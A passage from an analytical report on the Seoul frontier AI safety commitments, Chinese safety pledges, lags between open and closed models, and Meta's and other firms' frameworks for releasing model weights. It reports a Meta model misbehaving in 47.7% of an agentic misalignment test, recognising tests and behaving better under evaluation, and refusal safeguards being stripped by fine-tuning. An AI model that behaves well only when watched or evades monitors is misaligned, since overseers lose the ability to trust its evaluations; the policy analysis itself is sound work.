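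The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, also did not sign. It publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, which makes it more open than any of the companies, but its models are small and have never been near the frontier. A footnote limits the Seoul commitments to frontier AI, so signing would have required little of the institute.

New developers keep appearing. Raschka's survey of early 2026 includes Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Arcee AI, and two models with a trillion parameters each from Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate. Neither developer was an obvious candidate to sign in 2024. Unless new developers keep signing, the commitments will cover a shrinking share of the field, and the British government has added names only once.

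### Were they invited?

Singer provides the best evidence that anyone asked Chinese companies. He writes that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they realized that the pledge needed firms from the world's second AI power. He doesn't name the companies or report their answers, but he says their absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

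Alibaba and Tencent were the only Chinese companies on the UK government's list of participants for the 2023 Bletchley summit. The official list for Seoul includes Tencent but not Alibaba. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Baidu, ByteDance, StepFun, Xiaomi and the Allen Institute are on neither list. After the Seoul summit, the UK government said that "top companies" from China had attended in person, but Tencent is the only Chinese company on the Seoul list.

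Zhipu and Inflection AI signed the pledge without appearing on the Seoul participant list, so a company's absence from that list does not prove that nobody approached it about signing. Tencent, LG AI Research and SK Telecom attended but did not sign. The last two are from South Korea, the host country, so reluctance among Chinese firms cannot explain every missing signature.

No source reports that Tencent, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot refused to sign. Tencent almost certainly knew about the pledge and had a chance to join, since it had people at the summit. The organisers probably approached Alibaba, which was a well-known developer and had attended the previous summit, but nothing published confirms this. They may have overlooked DeepSeek, which Singer calls "previously little-known". Moonshot had a closed chatbot and little to draw the organisers' attention.

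Developers had a second opportunity to join in February 2025, when DeepSeek was already well known. The UK government added new names to its page for the commitments on 7 February, eighteen days after DeepSeek released R1. Ten days before that update, Singer had argued that the upcoming Paris summit was a chance to bring in more Chinese firms. MiniMax and 01.AI joined, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not.

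The Chinese government probably had not forbidden companies to sign, since three did, but it may have discouraged some more than others. DeepSeek had become politically important within weeks, and Premier Li Qiang had invited its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. DeepSeek might well have hesitated to sign a document written in London and Seoul because of that position, but this is a guess. It may also have seen no need to sign, because it had signed a Chinese pledge six weeks earlier.

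### What Chinese companies promised instead

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a pledge of their own on 24 December 2024. The text and signatures are in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), from the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Ant Group signed, as did all three Chinese companies that are now Seoul signatories. ByteDance took part through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. Moonshot, StepFun and Xiaomi did not sign.

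Under the pledge's six commitments, companies promise to set up safety teams and manage risk throughout a model's life, test models before releasing or updating them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and carry out safety research. Singer finds the language close to the Seoul text, and in places identical, and concludes that the Seoul pledge directly inspired it. Both documents call for red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, and ask companies to publish their models' limitations.

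The Seoul and Chinese texts differ most on what companies must do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Seoul signatories must define thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, withhold the model. The Chinese text calls only for companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines". It doesn't specify how severe a risk must be to cross one or what the company must then do, and it never commits anyone to withhold a model. It also sets no deadline for publishing a safety framework, although companies promise to disclose their safety measures in some form.

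Singer suggests that fixed red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show support for AI after its crackdown on technology firms. That is plausible, but companies anywhere would prefer to set their own baseline without consequences.

The tests also differ in emphasis. The Chinese commitments prioritize testing a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Under them, a company could test thoroughly for wrong medical advice without checking whether its model helps someone make a pathogen. Neither text lists particular dangers, but the Seoul text covers only severe risks.

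The Chinese text is stricter about ordinary security, however. It calls for encryption of operational data, regular attempts to break into the company's own systems, and an incident response procedure.

It also applies to AI models generally, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could not avoid testing a model by arguing that it trails the frontier.

Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese pledge mentions open release. Under its first commitment, companies should "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The wording remains in an updated bilingual version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The Chinese text there is slightly more specific than the English. It means roughly that companies take corresponding safety measures when they open-source something, which ties the duty to the moment of release.

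Still, the clause does not define an appropriate measure. A company could comply by training its model to refuse dangerous requests and publishing a warning, even though anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals. The clause is written on the assumption that companies will publish weights, and it calls for care in doing so but includes no guidance on when they should not publish.

### How much came of the Chinese pledge

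The Chinese commitments are voluntary, but the organisers followed up quickly. CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the data they used for testing. Concordia AI notes that CAICT encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risk and cited the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Singer argues that the pledge should also be taken seriously because recommendations and an industry pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

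By July 2025 a website for the pledge summarised 43 common practices, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found that the summaries were generic and revealed little about any particular company. That month the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-backed network of research institutes, released an update to the pledge. The update added commitments to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" and to take part in international exchanges. It did not define the frontier risks, and it dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots.

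Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE joined at that point. They make phones, network equipment and security products, and none is a leading open-weight developer. Sources conflict over whether DeepSeek remained a signatory. Concordia AI says the five joined the original seventeen, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) says DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Both could be right if the organisers carried over the old signatures without asking companies to sign again.

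China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against treating the Chinese pledge as proof that both sides worry about the same things. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, so a pledge about it may refer to stolen data or forbidden content as easily as to a model that helps someone build a weapon. Two of the pledge's six commitments are about data and infrastructure, which partly supports this warning.

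*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a report that DeepSeek has evaluated its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks but has not published the results. It also cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts graded nine companies, gave Alibaba's cloud division a D- and DeepSeek an F. Neither had published a safety framework. The panel thought Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, but attributed both companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. Staying outside the Seoul commitments did not by itself determine a company's grade, since Mistral signed them and came last.

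### The rules that bind these companies anyway

Chinese law applies to these companies whatever they have pledged. Since August 2023, they have had to register public-facing generative AI services and pass a security assessment before launch. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares the process to licensing and counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* says providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A recommended national standard of April 2025 sets out tests for 31 categories of risk, and an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring AI risks. A separate governance framework covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and the misuse of open models, but it is not binding.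 The binding rules deal mainly with content and security and include no explicit test of whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed that companies obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad. This could have given the state a say over open releases, but Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that open-source technologies would be approved automatically. Some observers they trust say the proposal may have more to do with preventing foreign purchases of Chinese start-ups.

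### How far open models trail closed ones

The absence of these companies matters more because their models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag grows each day until a better open model comes out, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December 2026. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind their best internal models could be greater.

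Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, about the capability gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months using a different measure, METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. On the general index that Mozilla reproduces for 1 September 2026, closed models took the first four places and open models the next four.

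All these estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may raise a model's scores on those tests above its performance elsewhere. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Across these estimates, the best open models trail the best closed ones by three to ten months, depending on the test, and developers outside the commitments made the open models that came closest.

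### What the signatories could have held back

Someone looking for the most dangerous downloadable model needs only one, and will presumably choose the most capable. A simple way to measure the coverage of the Seoul commitments is therefore to check whether the developer of the strongest open-weight model on a given date had signed them.

| Date | Strongest open-weight model | Developer | Signatory? |
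|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Meta | Yes |
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | No |

The commitments covered the strongest open model on the day of the announcement but not on the two later dates. The May 2024 ranking is the least certain of the three, because DeepSeek-V2 and the largest Qwen1.5 model were so close behind Meta's model that the choice of benchmark could affect the order.

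Raschka's scores for December 2026 make it possible to estimate what restraint by either group would have changed. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368 on the index he used. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323.

If all twenty signatories had withheld their open-weight models, Ergo and all the others from Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu would not have been available to download. The most capable downloadable model would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the same score of 337.

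If instead the signatories had published as they did and every outsider had withheld its weights, the best open model would have been Ergo or a better model from another signatory. The highest open score would have been at least 323, which closed models had first reached 177 days earlier. The outsiders therefore raised the maximum by at most 14 points, a modest gain equal to 84 days of progress at the closed frontier. Neither group could have kept open models far behind the frontier by withholding its own weights, because the other group was publishing models nearly as good.

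The calculation uses general ability, but a model that ranks lower overall could be the most useful one for a particular kind of attack. It also assumes that each company's releases are independent of the others'. In practice, developers learn from rivals' published models, so if the signatories had held back releases for a long time, the outsiders might have slowed too, by an amount these scores cannot measure.

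The signatories have more influence than the ranking suggests because some of their models are widely used. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes the use of open models as "brutally concentrated", even though far more companies publish them than sell leading closed ones. A signatory's model can be popular without being the best, as OpenAI's gpt-oss was, with three million downloads a month. If such a company withheld a model or made its safeguards harder to remove, many ordinary users and careless businesses would face less risk, but a capable attacker could download Kimi instead.

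## How does Meta's framework decide whether weights may be released?

Meta was the leading open-weight developer when it signed the Seoul commitments. It published a safety framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and replaced it in April 2026. Under both versions, Meta assigns each model one of three risk levels, which determines what Meta may do with the model. Under the second version, a model can have a higher risk level if Meta plans to publish its weights than if Meta runs it as a service.

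Meta may release a model in any form if it is at the lowest risk level. At the next level up, Meta may release the model only if safeguards bring the risk back down. A chatbot on Meta's own servers can meet that condition. Published weights could meet it only if their safeguards survive fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard. The framework therefore comes close to forbidding open release of the most capable models, unless Meta applies the condition loosely.

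### Version 1.1: from disasters to risk levels

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) named the Seoul commitments in the opening sentence on scope and adopted their definition of the models covered, those that "match or exceed" the most advanced. The glossary defines frontier AI more narrowly, as only models that exceed the most advanced ones, so a model that only matched them would not count. Because Meta was seldom ahead of the whole field, this difference could decide whether the framework applied to a release.

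Meta starts from the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities a model would need to cause them. Each outcome must meet four criteria. It must be plausible, meaning that Meta can trace a chain of causes and simulate part of it. It must be catastrophic, with devastating effects on a large scale. Those effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could currently cause it on that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools.

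Six outcomes met the criteria. Three involve cybercrime, such as the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. The other three involve chemical and biological weapons, such as a small group with little skill producing a known agent.

The "net new" requirement has the largest effect on open release, because existing tools include AI models that other companies have already published. If a rival's downloadable model can already guide a small group through making a toxin, that outcome is no longer new, and Meta could drop it from the framework and publish a model with the same ability. This is a form of the marginal-risk argument, and it makes Meta's limits depend on what its competitors release.

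For each catastrophic outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios, each describing one essential part of the route to it, such as a small cell learning to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta lists the abilities a model would need to support that part and tests for them. If the model has them all, Meta investigates whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, which may involve comparing how well people do with and without the model.

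According to the glossary, a model is uniquely enabling if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If Meta and a competitor each had a model that could guide the same attack, neither would be uniquely enabling, even though each would be sufficient, because the attacker could use the other one.

Meta rates a model critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta then stops development and limits access to a few experts. It rates a model high if the model gives "significant uplift", meaning it makes people considerably better at the tasks involved, but does not enable the whole scenario. Meta does not release such a model, and only a core research team may use it. Any model below that level is rated moderate, and Meta may release it, including the weights.

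Read literally, these definitions don't cover a model that enables a whole scenario, but not uniquely. Such a model isn't critical because it is replaceable, and it is too capable to count as high. Meta would presumably have treated it as high, though the definitions don't require this. Measured uplift also depends on competitors, because the glossary allows the comparison group in an uplift study to use existing AI models, and Meta's own model appears to add less when those models are better.

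Meta could still eventually release a model rated at either of the upper levels, high or critical. At the high level, Meta was to add safeguards until the risk was moderate, after which it could release the model. At the critical level, it would also look for further obstacles between the scenario and the disaster. If it found one, it would add the obstacle to the framework as a new scenario and assess the model again, which could lower the rating to high even if the model had not changed.

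Meta's framework sets no numerical threshold between its risk levels. Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to provide one, and it left the final judgement about uplift to senior decision-makers.

### What version 2 tightened and what it loosened

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the second version of the company's framework and has a new name. Most of the changes make it "more rigorous", as Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described it the next day, but the changes to what Meta may do with a dangerous model do not.

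| Point | Version 1.1 | Version 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced | Those more capable in a risk domain than Meta's earlier models or the field, those equal to a model Meta already found dangerous, or those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Tighter |
| Baseline for "net new" harm | All existing tools | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Tighter |
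| Test for the high level | Significant uplift | Could substantially contribute | Slightly tighter |
| Response at the high level | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Looser default |
| Response at the critical level | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Looser |
| Risk domains | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control | Tighter |
| Publication | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |

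A model "substantially contributes" to a scenario if it is a material factor in it. Meta's change log presents this as the new main standard for both upper levels, replacing "uniquely enable". The change affects release decisions less than it might appear, because version 1.1 already blocked release at significant uplift, a much lower threshold than unique enablement. Its main effect is to close the gap between the old levels, so a model that could guide an attack is now high risk whether or not another model could do the same.

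Meta still uses "uniquely enable" in one of the two conditions that define a critical model. A model is critical if deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment, or if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario. The glossary still describes a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor", but Meta has removed the sentence about scenarios that would not occur without the model.

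The new baseline for "net new" is probably the most important tightening of the rules for open weights. Meta now compares an outcome with what people could do without any general-purpose AI, so a rival's release can no longer take a catastrophic outcome out of the framework's scope. But the comparison group in an uplift study may still use existing AI models, so a strong competing model can still make Meta's contribution look smaller.

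Meta also lowered the level of security the target must have in its main hacking scenario, from a fully patched network with the best available defences in version 1.1 to a target with security typical of its kind in version 2. However, the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

Meta's definition of frontier AI largely closes the loophole that the Seoul footnote leaves for companies a few months behind the leaders. Once Meta has found that a model would be dangerous without safeguards, every later Meta model that is at least as advanced is in scope, even if other developers are far ahead. The computing threshold is less reliable. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that its newer methods match an earlier model's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. If so, dangerous models will increasingly fall below any fixed threshold, and Meta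 will have to identify them by their capabilities.

Version 2 loosens the two responses. At the high level, both versions let Meta release the model once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. But staff working under version 1.1 started from a refusal and needed a reason to lift it, while under version 2 they start from a planned launch and need evidence that the safeguards work, which a company in a hurry will find easier.

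At the critical risk level, version 1.1 required Meta to pause development while it investigated. Version 2 lets development continue if Meta has validated safeguards that reduce the risk, but it removes the procedure by which a critical model could be reclassified as high through a new scenario.

The new domain, loss of control, covers failures of testing before deployment and of monitoring in operation. Meta thinks such failures are about equally likely whatever the form of deployment. This is an odd position on open weights, since Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies. Version 2 counts only cases in which the model itself sabotages or evades the monitor.

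One of the domain's example limits allows a model capable of long autonomous tasks to misbehave at most 50% of the time in a test called Agentic Misalignment. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives a score of 47.7% for the model that Meta launched the day after the framework's date. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Nothing shows that Meta chose the limit to fit its own model, but a limit that lets a model misbehave half the time is a weak safeguard.

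Meta's chief AI officer oversees the whole process, and either that person or the director of alignment and risk approves a deployment. Meta recruited Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer in 2025 to lead its AI effort, so the executive responsible for producing competitive models also supervises the decision on whether they are safe to release. Version 2 of the framework adds confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who report breaches. No outside body has to approve a rating. Meta has also refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

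Version 2 does not mention the Seoul commitments, although Meta remains a signatory. In October 2026, Meta released a new open-weight model and said it had evaluated the model under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta did not explain in the announcement whether this is a new name for version 2 or a third set of rules.

### Extra tests before Meta publishes weights

Under version 2, Meta assesses a model together with the way it plans to release it. For a closed service, testers consider an attacker who can only send prompts and uses them to get around the model's refusals. For an open-weight release, they must also consider an attacker who can change the model by training it further, known as fine-tuning. Under version 1.1, testers had to consider how others might enhance a model with software tools, but the document mentioned fine-tuning only as a way to make a model safer.

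The testers also have to estimate how capable the model could become if other people modified it. If Meta is considering releasing the weights, the testers train a copy in the dangerous subject and measure the result. They may also remove its refusals, so that it attempts everything they ask. They want an upper bound on the model's capability, since anyone who downloads it can make the same changes and has unlimited time to do so.

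The same tests apply if Meta keeps the weights but lets customers fine-tune the model through its API. Using the same tests is reasonable for measuring capability, but with API access Meta can still inspect customers' training data and close their accounts.

A closed model can also become open later. Version 2 requires Meta to promptly update its preparedness report when a change in circumstances materially alters the earlier risk assessment, and gives the move from closed deployment to open release as an example. Meta therefore cannot simply reuse the rating from the closed launch.

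### How one model can pass and fail the same test

In the cyber test, for example, Meta begins with capture-the-flag challenges, which are simple hacking exercises where the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model works without guidance and has ten attempts at each exercise. Its score, called pass@10, is the probability that at least one of the ten succeeds. If the model scores below 75% in every category of exercise, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" for the main hacking scenarios and ends the test.

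Suppose a model scores 70% in its best category when Meta tests it as a service, with useful software tools but no retraining. It passes, so Meta may offer the service. To decide whether it can also publish the weights, Meta fine-tunes a copy on hacking tasks, and the score rises to 80%. The model is provisionally high risk for open release, and Meta may not publish the weights until it has run harder tests. Meta can still offer the closed service in the meantime.

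The two scores correspond to similar success rates on single attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, pass@10 would equal 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. A score of 70% would then correspond to success in about 11% of single attempts, 75% to about 13%, and 80% to about 15%. This conversion is rough because real exercises vary in difficulty, but it shows that a small improvement from fine-tuning can move a model across the threshold. Version 2 sets no minimum amount of data or computing power for that fine-tuning, so testers who put little effort into it could leave the same model at 74%.

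The harder tests include breaking into a simulated corporate network without setting off standard alarms, and writing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. If the fine-tuned copy cannot do these things, its rating returns to moderate and Meta may publish the weights. If it can, the model is high risk for open release, and Meta needs safeguards to reduce the risk. For cyber misuse, Meta lists safeguards such as filters on requests and answers, strict limits on use, identity checks and abuse monitoring. These all run on Meta's servers, so they would not protect published weights.

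The 75% screen now has little influence on the result, because any leading model will exceed it and go on to the harder tests. Meta gives Cybench, a public set of 40 exercises, as a possible source of simple challenges. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench with a single attempt at each exercise, and ten attempts would almost certainly have taken it past 75%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% with single attempts. For the harder tests, Meta relies on "reliable and consistent success" and a few examples instead of one fixed score. Muse Spark completed none of the ten longer attack scenarios in one such test, CyScenarioBench, and Meta rated the model's cyber risk "moderate or lower".

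### Refusal scores mean little once the weights are public

For biological risk, Meta relies more on refusals. If a model is above the moderate level, Meta will release it only with evidence that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. As an example, version 2 uses BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. In this example, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in normal use, and at least 40% of the time under each attack in a typical range.

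Even for a closed service, 40% is a low standard. A model that just meets it can give harmful answers to 60% of requests under attack. If attempts were independent, it would refuse three in a row only about 6% of the time. Meta can defend this standard for a service because it can notice someone who keeps asking and close their account.

Once the weights are public, the criterion's usefulness depends on what counts as a "typical" attack. If Meta tests only prompts, a model could pass and still answer every dangerous request after a few hours of retraining. If Meta also tests retraining, as its rule on open-weight attackers suggests, the model would have to refuse 40% of dangerous requests after someone had trained it to refuse none. That would be an excellent standard, but few if any existing models could meet it. Version 2 does not specify which attacks count. It allows Meta to raise the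 percentages for riskier deployments, but a higher score against prompts would not protect against retraining.

Muse Spark scored 98% on BioTIER, a refusal test, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta ran its refusal tests on the deployed system instead of the model alone, so the score reflects any protections around the model. Those protections would be missing for someone who had only the weights.

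For open weights, a lack of dangerous ability is a more credible safeguard than refusals. If a fine-tuned copy still performs at the moderate level, nobody has to rely on the model refusing. Meta could try to limit dangerous ability by filtering the training data, which version 2 allows but does not require.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta's main releases since it signed the pledge show how it has used this discretion.

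| Release | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Open |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | Closed at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open |

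Llama 4 was the first major release after version 1.1 of the framework, coming two months later. The framework probably did not apply to it, because the glossary covered only models that exceed the best closed ones, and Llama 4 trailed them. Version 1.1 also did not require a separate preparedness report. Llama 4 is therefore a poor test of whether the framework could restrain Meta.

A year later, Meta's strongest model was Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes as proprietary. The article also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the Muse family would include new open models. Meta's post on its safety work confirms that Muse Spark launched on 8 April. The preparedness report is dated 28 April, so the published text is either a later revision or came out almost three weeks after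 the model.

Before adding safeguards to Muse Spark, Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out one of the chemical or biological scenarios in its framework, and it rated the model "high risk" in that domain. It then added refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. With these in place, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" for use in Meta AI, its own assistant.

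The new standard seems to have made a difference here. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on the difficult steps in making and using chemical and biological weapons. One of them matched Muse Spark's 92% on carrying out an operation and beat it on biological threats, by 56.3% to 50%. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, by 66.7% to 53.3%. Meta rated Muse Spark high under version 2. Under version 1.1, it could have argued that its model was not uniquely enabling, because a downloadable model already offered much the same help.

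All these ratings are less certain because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta followed up and found an effect on behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

Meta gave its later closed models similar ratings. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assigns the same risk levels to a version that reasons for longer and uses several copies of the model together. In its report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) again found high risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" risk after them.

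These findings would have been a good safety reason to keep Muse Spark's weights private, since two of the three main safeguards depend on monitoring users. But the explanations at the time were mostly commercial. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, connects the closed model with Meta's product ambitions and with an expensive reorganisation of its AI labs after critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated Llama 4's training data. Safety may also have played a part, but the commercial motive makes the closed release weak evidence that the framework restrained Meta.

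### How the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 came out

On 10 August 2026, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a small 30-billion-parameter model. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives it 35 points on a general index, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". This is the simple case under the framework, because it doesn't matter much that people can remove a model's refusals if the model itself is not dangerous.

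On the same day, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). That was a much harder case because the two previous versions had both been high risk before safeguards, and 1.2 was stronger than either. Tenten, a technology consultancy, notes that 1.2 scored 56.8 on Artificial Analysis' index, up from 53.2 for version 1.1, with most of the improvement in work the model carries out autonomously.

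Meta released the weights on 15 October, 66 days after promising to. It called the model Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. Muse Spark 1.3 had come out in early September, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported then that the company would not say whether it would release that model's weights too.

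In the announcement, Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own. It also said the model had met the new framework's thresholds for release. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

The earlier Muse Spark models needed safeguards to bring their risk down to moderate, and the first model's safeguards depended partly on monitoring users. Neither monitoring nor additional safety training is dependable once the weights are public. Meta may have found that a retrained copy was still not dangerous, or removed dangerous knowledge from the model. Either would satisfy version 2. Meta may also have relaxed the condition in its new framework, or it may have counted refusals that an attacker could strip out, which version 2 would not allow. Its announcement gives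 no results from hostile fine-tuning that would show which of these happened.

Under version 2, Meta must publish a preparedness report "in a timely manner" for every open frontier release, which allows it to publish the report after the release. A late report does less harm for a closed model, because Meta can still respond to criticism by restricting the service. Outside experts could read the full evidence on Muse Spark Open only after the decision to release it had become irreversible. Meta had also publicly promised the weights more than two months before it announced that the model had met the thresholds, so it would have been embarrassing to find in September that the model had failed. Anyone relying on this announcement could not tell whether Meta had followed its framework, a difficulty that Stelling and colleagues also found with frameworks in general.

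Meta's stated reasons for opening the model were again mostly about competition and access. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wanted lower American barriers to open models to help compete with Chinese rivals. Lambert noted that Meta released its weights before two Western competitors, Reflection and Mistral, could release theirs.

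Zuckerberg also makes a safety argument for publishing weights, though it is very different from the framework's. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and warns against concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions. On this view, publishing weights protects people because many people with capable models can keep any one company or state in check. The argument has some force when the danger is large institutions misusing their power, but much less when it is a small group with a biological weapon, one of the dangers Meta's thresholds are supposed to catch, because other people's access to the same model would not stop the attack.

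## How do the other published frameworks treat weight release?

Besides Meta, nine signatories have both released model weights and published a safety framework: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Google, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic and Magic have frameworks too, but neither releases weights.

Most of these frameworks have a general rule against deploying a model whose risks the company cannot control. That rule covers open release if publishing weights counts as deployment. OpenAI also calls for extra tests on any model whose weights it plans to publish. Eight of the nine frameworks have rules for protecting weights against theft, but these are meant for weights the company wants to keep secret, so they don't determine whether it may publish them.

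### General rules on deployment

METR's comparison of company frameworks, updated in December 2025, identifies nine common elements. Three matter most for open release: a promise not to deploy a dangerous model until safeguards are ready, security for the weights, and a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities in testing so that the results don't underestimate what it can do.

The table gives METR's findings on these three elements. Quotations are from the frameworks. For Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, the second column summarises the risks METR lists.

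| Company | Wording or coverage | Can halt deployment | Weight security | Full elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "will apply appropriate safeguards" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Malicious use and harmful outputs | No | Yes | No |
| G42 | "substantially enhanced safeguards" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | "informing decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
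| Naver | Loss of control and misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and discrimination | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | "thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize" | Yes | Yes | No |

Only OpenAI's wording in the table mentions releasing weights. METR's nine elements do not include publishing weights, so a "yes" means a framework has a general rule, which the company may or may not have written with open release in mind.

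A general rule can still strictly limit weight release. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines its thresholds as the capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A model can lose its mitigations soon after its weights are published. If Google applied its definition consistently, it could not publish the weights of a model that had reached a threshold.

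Whether a general rule works this way depends on what the company tests. As with Meta's refusal tests, a company that tests a model only in the form it plans to release could mistake removable refusals for working safeguards. A commitment to full elicitation makes this mistake less likely, but METR finds such a commitment in only five of the nine frameworks, and it does not have to include fine-tuning.

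Cohere and Nvidia are the two companies without a condition for halting deployment, and both publish the weights of their strongest models. Nvidia does have conditions for halting development, which could stop a dangerous model earlier, but Cohere has none. Cohere's framework is mainly about harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. METR also finds no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, in which all three promised to set thresholds for severe risks.

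These rules have rarely prevented Google, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI or xAI from releasing a model, because these companies publish only their weaker models, which are usually well below their own thresholds. The rules matter more for Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Nvidia, which publish their strongest models.

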